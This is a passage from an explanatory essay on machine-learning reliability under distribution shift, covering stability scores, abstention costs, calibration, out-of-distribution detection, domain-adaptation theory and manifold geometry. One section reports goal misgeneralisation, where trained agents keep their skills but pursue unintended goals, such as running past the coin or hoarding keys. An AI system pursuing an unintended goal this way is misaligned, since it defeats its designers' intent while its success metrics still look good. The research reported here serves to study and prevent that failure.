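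The drop is still worth knowing, because it measures how well the score before deployment predicts the score afterwards. A hospital that planned for A's 5% error rate will get three times as many errors, which is a serious planning problem but not a reason to buy B.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) compares each model with two references. The models predict the paths of road users for self-driving. The team split about 45,000 recorded driving scenarios in three ways, each time training on the more usual ones and testing on the unusual remainder. The first test set had the most bystanders irrelevant to the car's behaviour, whom the team then erased. The second had the situations most relevant to safety, and the third had distinctive road layouts. The team used a random split as the condition without shift.

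*Quality* compares a model with a naive predictor that receives neither a map nor the positions of other road users. *Stability* compares it with the same model in the random split. For each measure of error, the team computes

$$\rho = \frac{\text{error of the reference}}{\text{error of the model}}$$

once on familiar scenarios and once on the held-out ones. The score for a shift is $\sqrt{\rho_{\text{familiar}}\,\rho_{\text{held-out}}}$, averaged over five error measures, and a score above 1 means that the model beat the reference. Averaged over the three shifts, the results are:

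| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive predictor ranks first on stability despite ranking last on quality. Navarro and colleagues explain that a weak predictor may degrade little because its performance was already poor. AutoBot is a real counterpart of system A. On the safety-relevant scenarios, the share in which its predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path rose by 45%, from 2.2% to 3.2%. Wayformer's share rose by 27%, from 5.2% to 6.6%, which is still more than twice AutoBot's. AutoBot has the lowest collision rate under every shift, even though its stability score is the worst in the table.

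Using two references is clearly better than using one, but the stability score still has weaknesses. The score averages over several measures and over both familiar and held-out scenarios, so Wayformer gets 1.03 on the safety-relevant shift, better than with no shift, even though collisions increase. The score also compares a model's errors on different sets of scenarios, and some sets are easier. The held-out road layouts are mostly straight, and the naive predictor's best guess of the final position misses by 7.7 metres there, against 10.7 metres in the random split. This makes the naive predictor look more stable than it probably is. Navarro and colleagues describe the choice of a naive reference as an open problem, since the simplest predictors are too weak for informative comparisons and learned ones are harder to interpret.

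### What a decision costs

Accuracy treats all errors alike and has no place for abstention. Suppose that a correct action costs nothing, a wrong action costs 10, and abstaining costs 1, perhaps because a doctor has to look at the case. If a system errs on a share $e$ of all cases and abstains on a share $a$, the average cost per case is

$$10e + 1a.$$

Suppose an error has a loss of 10 and an abstention has a loss of 1. A system that always acts and errs on 15% of cases has an average loss of 1.5. A system that abstains on 20% of cases and errs on another 3% has an average loss of $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$, a third as much, although it gives the right answer in only 77% of cases, compared with 85% for the first. Even a system that abstained on every case would have a lower average loss than the first, at 1.

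The ranking can change if errors and abstentions are weighted differently. The second system avoids 12 errors per hundred cases but adds 20 abstentions, so it is better only if an error is more than about 1.7 times as bad as an abstention. Each abstention may also do more harm as abstentions become more frequent. With the 208 daily arrivals of the Australian triage study, a 20% abstention rate would send about 42 patients a day to a doctor for individual review. If a distribution shift pushed the rate to 80%, about 166 patients would need review, and those at the back of the queue would wait longer. Some decisions have no low-risk default. A car on a motorway, for example, can't simply stop whenever its software is uncertain.

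Under the original penalties, the best rule for a single case is to abstain whenever the probability of error exceeds 10%, because the expected penalty for acting is then more than 1. To follow this rule, the system needs an accurate estimate of that probability.

### Warning signals

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Dymond describes several measures of calibration, including *expected calibration error*, which sorts predictions into bands by confidence and adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The *E99 error* is the error rate among predictions that the model makes with 99% certainty. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are yes.

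Overconfidence defeats the abstention rule. Suppose system A still reports 95% confidence in every case after its accuracy has fallen to 85%. At 95% confidence, the expected loss from acting is 0.5, which is less than the loss from abstaining, so the system never abstains. But at its actual accuracy, the expected loss from acting is 1.5.

The way many classifiers compute confidence gives a reason to expect this error far from the training data. They turn a score $z$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the simplest case, $z$ is proportional to the distance from the boundary between the two classes. The model then reports 88% confidence at $z=2$, 98% at $z=4$ and 99.995% at $z=10$. An input far from every training example may also be far from the boundary, and the model is then nearly certain about it. The formula measures how clearly the input falls on one side of the boundary,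 which reflects *aleatoric* uncertainty, or uncertainty from randomness in the data. A warning about unfamiliar inputs depends on *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of models' confidence under shift, partly using images with increasing amounts of artificial corruption. Calibration generally got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on ordinary test data didn't guarantee good calibration under shift. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best overall. The figures describe 2019 classifiers and don't carry over to current models. Caution is still warranted, because adjusting a model's confidence on familiar data doesn't tell developers how far its confidence will be from its accuracy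 on unfamiliar data.

Another approach is to ignore the classifier and train a generative model to estimate how probable an input is. Unfamiliar inputs should then get low probability, but they do not always. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on CIFAR's photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR photographs.

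A toy calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a picture consists of $d$ independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The picture with the highest density is all zeros, and its density is about $e^{d/2}$ times that of a typical sample. For CIFAR's 3,072 numbers, that factor is $e^{1536}$. Yet an all-zero picture would almost never appear in a sample, because there are vastly more pictures whose numbers vary. House-number pictures have less varied pixel values than CIFAR photographs, which raises their density in a similar way. A high density therefore doesn't show that an input is typical of the training data.

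Researchers have also measured distance in the classifier's own representation. One method fits a Gaussian distribution to the training examples of each class and flags inputs that lie far from every class. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023) suggests *feature collapse* as one reason such methods underperform without tuning on OOD examples. The network may map unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones, so distance cannot separate them. Tuning on OOD examples helps with the kinds of shift the developers anticipated, but warnings are most valuable for shifts they did not anticipate.

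Even the best detector of unfamiliar inputs in the 2026 materials benchmark *MOOD* barely beat chance. Detection may be much easier where those inputs look obviously different, but a designer can't assume that a working detector exists for every system.

Built-in structure can make unusual inputs harder to detect. A network designed to ignore rotation can't flag a rotated image as unusual. That is desirable for photographs of cells, but it is a problem for handwritten digits, because a rotated 6 can become a 9.

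Even a good detector produces many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Of every 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Developers can reduce false alarms by looking for changes across a week's inputs instead of judging each one, but then the warning may come too late for the first patients affected.

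### Competent pursuit of the wrong aim

An agent can also fail without becoming any less capable. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin brought a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually running past the coin on the way. It behaved as if its aim were to go right, which in training had led to the same behaviour as aiming for the coin.

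The team found the same pattern in other games. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, went for a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third received a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training, keys were scarce and worth collecting. When the team supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which gained it nothing.

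This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent stays competent under the shift but its behaviour serves an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the model must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. The CoinRun agent seems to meet this condition, since reaching a coin takes much the same running and jumping as reaching the wall.

A degradation curve can fail to show that an agent has learned the wrong goal. If the curve plots how often the agent reaches the end of the level alive, it stays high even when the agent doesn't collect the coin. If it plots reward, it falls, but it looks the same as the curve of an agent that keeps dying, and the two problems need different remedies. The fall from missed coins also appears only if the testers move the coin. If they only made the levels longer, darker and more crowded, they could measure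 a shallow slope and never learn that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin.

Abstention may not help either, because an agent that has learned to go right can assign high confidence to that action, and a coin in the middle of a level may not look unusual.

Built-in structure might also help a system pursue the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates those results. Better predictions should reduce incompetent behaviour in new situations, but if the evaluations are systematically biased, they can also make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, if a mouse's evaluations favour the wrong corner of a maze, building in the maze's correct geometry might help it reach that corner faster.

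Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In the maze, however, the agent kept using location as a guide until the team had spread the cheese over quite a large region.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why training may fail to teach the right goal when few levels distinguish it from a wrong one. Suppose that pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than $C$ in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels. In the remaining levels, pursuing the wrong goal also achieves the right one as well as possible. Ordinary training maximises average reward, but in practice it stops within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.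 If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within that distance pursues the wrong goal perfectly and falls short of the maximum deployment reward by more than $\beta C$.

For example, suppose that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and 90% of deployment mazes, and that a mouse loses more than 0.8 by ignoring the cheese in those mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which may be too little for the training process to correct, but more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and the CoinRun result shows that training may well produce a better one. Which policy training produces depends on the inductive biases of the model and the training method, so built-in structure could make the better policy either more or less likely.

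Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward under any deployment distribution over the same set of levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than ordinary training but didn't always find such a policy. The proof assumes that the designers can generate the revealing levels during training, such as mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and that the reward is correct in them.

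## What can be proved about unfamiliar inputs

Like the minimax-regret proof, every guarantee about unfamiliar inputs needs some assumption that links them to the training data. A short argument shows why.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a triage model learned only from adults, and 40% of the patients at its new hospital are children. Now imagine two worlds in which the correct answers are the same for every adult but opposite for every child, so a child who needs urgent care in one world can safely wait in the other. Both worlds produce identical training data, because the data includes only adults.

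Any fixed yes/no predictor is right about each child in exactly one of the worlds. Its errors on children in the two worlds therefore add up to 40% of all cases, so in at least one world it errs on 20% or more. For example, if its errors on children make up 5% of all cases in world A, they make up 35% in world B. Tossing a coin for each child gives 20% in each world on average. A larger network, a different architecture or a million more adults would make no difference, because the argument holds however the predictor was built.

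World B is absurd, and the argument doesn't assume that the two worlds are equally likely. But the reason for dismissing world B comes from knowledge of physiology, not from the training data. A designer who knows something that rules out world B can build it into the model, which will then give world A's answers. This is a legitimate use of built-in structure, but it can't make world A the actual one.

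However, a system that is allowed to abstain can avoid errors on children in both worlds by abstaining on every child.

### Overlap between old and new inputs

The simplest useful assumption is that the new inputs are all of kinds that occur in training, only in different proportions. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of the training and deployment distributions $P$ and $Q$, and suppose that $q(x) \le C\,p(x)$ for every input. Suppose also that the correct answers stay the same (covariate shift). If $\ell(x)$ is the model's probability of error on input $x$, then

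$$R_Q(f) = \int \ell(x)\,q(x)\,dx \;\le\; C\int \ell(x)\,p(x)\,dx = C\,R_P(f).$$

With $C = 10$, an error rate of 1% in training conditions can rise to at most 10%. It reaches 10% if, for example, 1% of the training patients were over ninety, the model was wrong about all of them and right about everyone else, and 10% of the new patients are over ninety.

Outside the support of the training distribution, $p(x)$ is zero and no finite $C$ exists, so the bound guarantees nothing about the children. Even inside the support, $C$ can be very large. If a patient's record has fifty independent measurements and the density ratio for each can reach 1.2, the ratio for the whole record can reach $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. The bound would then be useful only if the model's error rate on familiar inputs were well below one in 9,100. A hospital also can't easily verify $C$. It can learn from unlabelled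 records that one age band has become ten times as common, but it can't rule out a much higher ratio in a small group that the samples missed.

### Smoothness

An assumption of smoothness can reach beyond the support. Suppose that the model outputs a score, such as a probability of admission, and that its score changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose that the true answer $f^*$ changes by at most $L^*$ per unit. Take a new input $x$ at distance $d$ from a training input $x_0$ on which the model's error is at most $e$. Going from $x$ to $x_0$ and back gives

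$$|f(x)-f^*(x)| \le \underbrace{|f(x)-f(x_0)|}_{\le L_f d} + \underbrace{|f(x_0)-f^*(x_0)|}_{\le e} + \underbrace{|f^*(x_0)-f^*(x)|}_{\le L^* d} \le e + (L_f+L^*)\,d.$$

With $e = 0.02$ and both constants equal to 1, the bound is 0.22 at $d = 0.1$ and 2.02 at $d = 1$. For scores between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, so the bound stops being informative at about $d = 0.49$.

This is probably the closest elementary mathematics comes to a guarantee of graceful degradation, since the permitted error grows in proportion to distance. It also applies off a manifold, with $d$ measured from the nearest training point on it. Engineers can calculate an upper limit for $L_f$ from a network's weights and train the network to keep it low. But $L^*$ is a property of the world, so even a perfectly flat model, with $L_f = 0$, still has the term $L^*d$ in its bound. As with the triage queue, a limit on the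 error of a score doesn't limit the error of a decision based on it.

Researchers have extended this kind of bound from single inputs to whole distributions by replacing $d$ with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the training inputs would have to move to become the new ones. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, object that such bounds are informative only for small shifts. Their example is a cube of inputs whose sides grow from length 1 to $1+\delta$. The distance between the uniform distributions on the two cubes grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. For 300 dimensions and a stretch of 10%, the root-mean-square version of the distance is 1, which makes the bound as useless as it was for $d = 1$ above. More training data doesn't help either, because the penalty for distance stays the same however accurate the model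 becomes on familiar inputs.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Overlap and smoothness treat all differences between old and new inputs alike. But a difference matters only if it could affect the classifiers under consideration. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, used this idea to derive a bound that much later theory builds on. Let $H$ be the class of yes/no classifiers that the learner may choose from. For every $h$ in $H$,

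$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_P(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

Here $R_P(h)$ is the *source error*, the error rate of $h$ on the training distribution $P$. The *divergence* $d_{H\Delta H}$ is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, between how often the two disagree under $P$ and how often they disagree under the new distribution $Q$. The *joint error* $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of error rates on $P$ and $Q$ that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve.

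The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$.

1. On new inputs, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most the rate on old inputs plus half the divergence, by the definition of the divergence.
3. On old inputs, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their two error rates combined.

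The bound is the sum of these terms. Suppose a classifier errs on 4% of old cases, and the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 5% of old inputs and 15% of new ones, so half the divergence is 0.10. If the best joint classifier errs on 1% of old cases and 2% of new ones, $\lambda$ is 0.03, and the new error rate is at most $0.04 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.17$.

A hospital can estimate the source error with an ordinary held-out test and the divergence from unlabelled records. Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating the divergence by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The better it does this, the larger the divergence. But $\lambda$ includes an error rate on new cases, so nobody can check it without correct labels from the new hospital. If the correct labels for the new patients were different, so that $\lambda$ was 0.60, but the classifier class, old data and unlabelled new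 records stayed the same, the bound would be 0.74 and the hospital's measurements would not change.

The estimates also need a lot of data. With finite samples, the bound has an extra term that depends on the VC dimension of $H$, a measure of how flexible the class is. Linear classifiers on nine measurements have a VC dimension of 10. At 95% confidence, the extra term for them is about 0.57 with 10,000 unlabelled records from each hospital, and still about 0.07 with a million from each.

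The bound shows precisely what built-in structure can do. In the two-worlds example, if $H$ is flexible enough to fit either world perfectly, $\lambda$ is zero in both. But $H$ then contains two classifiers that agree on every adult and disagree on every child, so half the divergence is at least 0.40. Suppose a designer restricts $H$ to classifiers that give world A's answers for children and disagree with each other about at most 10% of adults. If the mix of adults stays the same, half the divergence falls to at most 0.04. This is a real gain in world A, but in world B every classifier in $H$ is wrong about every child, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.40. The restriction shrinks the divergence, which anyone could measure, but $\lambda$ is now small only if the designer was right. Rotation symmetry works the same way. Classifiers that ignore rotation can't disagree more on rotated photographs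 than on upright ones, so the divergence caused by rotation is zero.

Some methods try to reduce the divergence by learning a representation in which old and new inputs look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which such a representation has a low error on the old inputs but not on the new ones. For example, a network can make patients from two hospitals look alike by matching one hospital's sick patients with the other's healthy patients.

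### Why covariate shift is a weak assumption

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learner can, in general, make up for a large $\lambda$ or a large divergence by studying the unlabelled inputs. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are enough together, by the bound above, but the paper shows that covariate shift cannot replace either one.

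The central construction interleaves old and new inputs. Suppose the old hospital's monitor records only odd pulse rates and the new hospital's monitor records only even ones. The two sets of readings have nearly the same distribution over any range of pulses, so the divergence for simple cut-off rules is small. Covariate shift also holds, because no reading occurs at both hospitals and so no reading's correct answer can differ between them. Yet if every odd reading meant "wait" and every even reading meant "urgent", a model trained at the first hospital would be wrong about every patient at the second.

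No doctor would believe this, but excluding it requires a further assumption, such as smoothness. The same problem arises in realistic data whenever inputs rarely repeat exactly. If no two patients have identical records, the assumption that the same input keeps the same answer does not constrain the answer for the next patient.

The theorems use the two-worlds argument. They show that, for suitable input distributions, any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling satisfies the stated pair of assumptions but leaves the learner wrong on at least half of the new cases with probability at least one half. More unlabelled data from the new hospital doesn't help, because both worlds would produce the same records.

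The paper also shows that a popular remedy, giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs, can increase error. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each classifier answers "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it. In training, the correct answer is "yes" except between 0.7 and 0.9, so the best cut-off is 0.7, which errs only on inputs above 0.9. If all the new inputs are above 0.9, reweighting favors the training examples there, whose answers are "yes", and moves the cut-off to 1. This reduces the error on the new inputs from 100% to zero if their correct answers are also "yes", but raises it from zero to 100% if they are "no", and the learner has the same data in both cases.

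Stronger assumptions don't always make the problem practical. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related, the total sample needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of that sample can be unlabelled data from the new distribution, which is often easy to get. *Domain adaptation* (2012) has a result more relevant to structured systems. It proves that if the learner's output has to come from a predefined class, it may be impossible to replace all the data from the new distribution with data from the old one.

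### Certifying the error or rejecting the data

The impossibility theorems apply to learners that must always produce a classifier. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) allows the learner to reject the new data instead. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs, and outputs a classifier only if it accepts the new inputs. It must meet two requirements, each with high probability. *Soundness* means that whenever it accepts, the classifier's error on the new distribution is at most a chosen $\varepsilon$. *Completeness* means that it accepts if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. Without completeness, a learner could meet the soundness requirement by rejecting everything.

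A two-dimensional case shows how a learner can bound its error rate on new inputs without any new labels. Suppose a straight line through the origin separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, and the training data determine the line's direction to within 1° either way. All the lines that remain possible give the same answer except inside a thin double wedge around the estimated line. The learner counts how many new inputs fall in the wedge. If only 0.5% do, its error rate is at most about 0.5%, wherever the other inputs lie, and it can accept. If 30% do, it rejects. The new distribution can pass this test even if it is completely different from the old one.

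This method fails if the line needn't pass through the origin, because nearly all the training examples might then be on one side of it, making its direction hard to determine. Klivans and colleagues instead compare *moments*, which are averages such as the mean of each input, of its square and of the product of two inputs. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, two polynomials that are close on the old inputs are also close on the new ones. The learner can therefore certify any class of functions that each fit between two simple polynomials with a small average gap. Such classes include decision trees and intersections of several linear rules, when the training inputs follow certain standard distributions.

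The theory assumes nothing about the new inputs, but the soundness condition above does assume that a single function in the class gives correct answers on both old and new data. Without that assumption, the guarantee weakens to an error of at most a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable. If the class contains a function that fits each of the two worlds, the learner will reject the hospital with many children. If it contains only functions that fit world A, the learner can accept the hospital and be wrong.

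Even a correct structural assumption may not make certification practical. For a risk model, a natural assumption is monotonicity, meaning that a worse symptom never makes a patient less urgent. The time needed for ordinary learning of monotone functions of $n$ yes/no inputs grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt n}$ at a fixed accuracy, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner of their kind needs time that grows like $2^{n}$, up to a constant in the exponent. Ignoring constants, for 100 inputs ordinary learning would take about a thousand steps and a learner of their kind about $10^{30}$.

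Completeness is also a weak guarantee, because the learner may reject data that differ only slightly from the training data. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) introduced learners that must accept moderate shifts. A learner can also reject individual inputs, as in an older model called PQ learning. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) contrasts this with rejecting the whole test set. A hospital would usually prefer to reject individual inputs, since it needs to know which patients to send to a doctor.

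*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a result that connects the two kinds of rejection by converting a PQ learner into one that judges the whole test set and tolerates a shift of size $\theta$. If the PQ learner has an error of $\gamma$ and rejects a share $\eta$ of familiar inputs, the new learner's error is at most $\gamma + \eta + \theta$ plus a small allowance for sampling. With 2% error, 3% rejection, a tolerated shift of 5% and a sampling allowance of 1%, the certified error is 11%. This is much higher than 2%, but the learner can no longer reject the data because of a trivial difference.

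*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to numerical predictions and to some classes of neural networks. When the training inputs are bounded, its algorithms run as fast as the best known algorithms for learning without shift.

### Stable extrapolation in high dimension

Rejecting unfamiliar data doesn't help an engineer who needs predictions beyond the range of past simulations. Adcock and colleagues try to determine which functions allow extrapolation over large distances. Their answer involves *holomorphic* functions, which extend to complex numbers and have a derivative there. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are examples. If two holomorphic functions of one variable agree exactly on an interval of old inputs, they agree everywhere on the connected region where both are defined, including at new inputs outside the interval.

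However, real data are finite and noisy, and functions that nearly agree on the training range can diverge quickly outside it. One polynomial of degree 10 stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 but reaches about 7,563 at 1.5. If a model's error were this polynomial divided by a million, it would be undetectable in most training data from that interval but would reach about 0.0076 at 1.5. With a similar polynomial of degree 20, also divided by a million, the error at 1.5 would be more than 100.

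Adcock and colleagues control this instability with a bound that multiplies the error on familiar inputs by a factor $\Delta$, instead of adding a term for the distance between the distributions as the earlier bounds do. Let $\Delta$ be the largest possible ratio, for any two models in the chosen class, of their maximum difference in the new region to their root-mean-square difference on the training distribution. Then the error in the new region is at most $\Delta$ times the error on familiar inputs, plus a term that is small when a single model in the class can fit the truth closely in both places. If $\Delta$ grows slowly enough, better accuracy on familiar inputs produces better accuracy on unfamiliar ones, so the error can go to zero even though the distance between the distributions stays large. The additional term plays much the same role as $\lambda$, and here the assumption of holomorphy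 keeps it small.

In their setting, each of many inputs ranges from −1 to 1 during training and from $-\omega$ to $\omega$ in deployment. A number $b_i$ describes how irregularly the function may depend on input $i$, and a budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far the function extends into the complex numbers. The $b_i$ have to shrink fast enough along the sequence of inputs for a chosen $p$ between 0 and 1, where a smaller $p$ means faster shrinkage. If also

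$$\big(\zeta(\omega)^{2/p-1}-1\big)\sum_i b_i < \varepsilon, \qquad \zeta(\omega) = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2-1},$$

then the worst error anywhere in the larger box falls like $m^{1-1/p}$ with $m$ noise-free training examples, apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers every distribution inside that box, including one that never produces a familiar input. Putting numbers into the condition shows how far it reaches:

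| Error falls like | Largest $\omega$ if $\varepsilon = \sum b_i$ | Largest $\omega$ if $\varepsilon = 10\sum b_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/m$ ($p = 1/2$) | 1.027 | 1.337 |
| $1/\sqrt m$ ($p = 2/3$) | 1.061 | 1.809 |

Even with an enlargement of only 2.7%, more than nine in ten new cases would fall outside the training box if there were 100 input variables spread evenly over the larger box. The theory also permits ranges that grow without limit along the sequence of variables, provided the $b_i$ shrink fast enough. Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality". It is possible because the variables that may go far outside their training range are the ones on which the function depends most smoothly.

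In experiments on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the error on shifted inputs fell steadily as the training set grew, though more slowly than on familiar inputs. In the leave-hydrogen-out task, however, more data had increased the error. The theorems cover specially constructed networks that imitate polynomials, so they don't fully explain how the networks in the wing and fluid-flow experiments behaved. The polynomial method is generally impractical to compute.

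Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that holomorphy is a strong assumption. It holds for the solutions of many differential equations as their parameters vary, so the theory suits some scientific simulations. The assumption fails for a yes/no decision that switches at a threshold, because a holomorphic function can't jump. A controller could use the theory to predict the stress on a wing beyond the tested range, but the decision to ground the aircraft would still need a margin for the error in that prediction.

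## Manifold geometry: the argument and the measurements

The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a surface of much lower dimension. It is an assumption about where inputs can lie, whereas holomorphy is an assumption about how answers vary. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) gives the usual reason for believing it, which is that physical laws constrain what can occur. Pictures of one object, for example, vary mainly with the lighting and the position of the camera, however many pixels they have. The paper also cites a study in which 3×3 image patches, each a point in nine-dimensional space, lay approximately on a two-dimensional surface.

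### A robot arm on a circle

A robot arm one metre long turns about a fixed pivot. A camera measures the position of its tip as two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Since the arm can't stretch, every correct reading lies on a circle. The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, but it is a manifold with an *intrinsic dimension* of 1 because a single number, the angle $\theta$, is enough to locate any point on it.

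The system has to choose the motor torque that holds the arm still. If the arm needs a torque of 1 when it is horizontal and pointing right (θ = 0°), the correct torque is $\cos\theta$, which is positive when the arm points right, zero when it points straight up (90°) and negative when it points left. The training data cover only the quarter circle from 0° to 90°.

Distance along the circle can differ greatly from straight-line distance. Suppose a mechanical stop at 0° prevents the arm from making a full turn. Readings at 1° and 359° are then 3.5 centimetres apart in a straight line, but the tip has to travel 6.25 metres between them. The two positions are almost the same for holding the arm still but about as different as two positions can be for planning a movement, so the right distance depends on the decision as well as on the surface.

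### The case for using the surface

A system needs less data when the data's intrinsic dimension is low. If it takes ten examples to cover each dimension, a curve takes ten, a square takes a hundred and $d$ dimensions take $10^d$. In *Representation Gap* (2026), Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of 13 for the handwritten digits in MNIST, which have 784 pixels each, and 18 for the CIFAR photographs, each described by 3,072 numbers.

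The surface also provides a useful way to define what lies between two readings. The straight-line midpoint of the readings at 0° and 90° is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is 29 centimetres inside the circle, where the tip can never be. The midpoint along the circle is the reading at 45°, which is a real position of the arm.

Readings away from the surface can trigger a warning. If the camera measures the tip at 60 centimetres from the pivot, something is wrong with the arm or the camera. A system with the circle built in can detect this without any examples of faults, which is an advantage over detectors that need examples of unfamiliar inputs.

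Geometry can even help on parts of the surface with no training data. A function on a full circle must return to its starting value after 360°, and the simplest functions that do so have the form $a + b\cos\theta + c\sin\theta$. Three exact training readings from a quarter of the circle determine $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the resulting model gives the right torque everywhere on the circle. A quadratic function of the angle fits the same quarter to within 0.024, but at 180° it gives a torque of −2.66 instead of −1.

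### The representation gap

Perera and colleagues turn the advantage of low dimension into a formula. For each point on the true surface, they take the squared distance to the nearest point that the trained model can produce. The average of these squared distances is the *representation gap*. With $n$ training examples and intrinsic dimension $d$, it shrinks like

$$\frac{J}{n^{2/d}},$$

where $J$ is a constant that depends on the shape of the surface and the distribution of the data. Halving the gap therefore takes $2^{d/2}$ times as much data. That is 1.4 times as much for a circle, 512 times for $d=18$, and $2^{1536}$ times for data that really filled all 3,072 dimensions.

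The main proof concerns diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. A diffusion model that minimised its training objective perfectly could produce only copies of its training examples. If its architecture has a built-in symmetry, it can also produce every copy transformed by that symmetry. On the surface of a sphere, the gap fell like $1/n$ for an ordinary model and like $1/n^2$ for a model with a rotation symmetry, because the symmetry left only one dimension to learn.

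Small networks trained on artificial shapes followed the formula closely, sometimes with as few as 50 examples. For real images, the team estimated the dimension but didn't test the formula on trained models. These estimates are uncertain. For the two most varied image collections, Perera and colleagues estimated 19 and 21, while earlier work gave ranges of 22–36 and 26–43. The difference matters because halving the gap takes about 1,400 times as much data at $d=21$ and about 3 million times as much at $d=43$.

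The result is about familiar inputs, because the average in the definition uses the same distribution as the training examples. Perera and colleagues say they follow this standard framework. For the robot arm, an ordinary model's gap on the training quarter would fall like $1/n^2$. But if the average covered the whole circle evenly, the gap could never fall below 1.39 square metres, because most of the circle would be far from every training example.

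A generator with rotation symmetry could produce the whole circle from one example. But rotating the arm changes the torque it needs, so a symmetry of the positions isn't necessarily a symmetry of the decision.

### On the learned quarter, beyond it and off the circle

How well the five premises behind a claim of reliability hold depends on where a new reading falls. A reading at 50° is new, but it lies on the part of the surface that the training data cover. The geometric argument is strongest here, and any sensible model that fits the nearby readings will be about right.

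A reading at 200° also lies on the circle, so premise 1, that new inputs share the structure, is still true. Premise 3, that what the model learned holds outside the training data, is in doubt. The table compares three models that fit all their training readings exactly. The quadratic was fitted to three error-free readings. The "one wave" model, $a + b\cos\theta + c\sin\theta$, was fitted to three evenly spaced readings. The "two waves" model adds terms in $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ and was fitted to five evenly spaced readings. For both wave models, the reading at 45° was wrong by 0.01.

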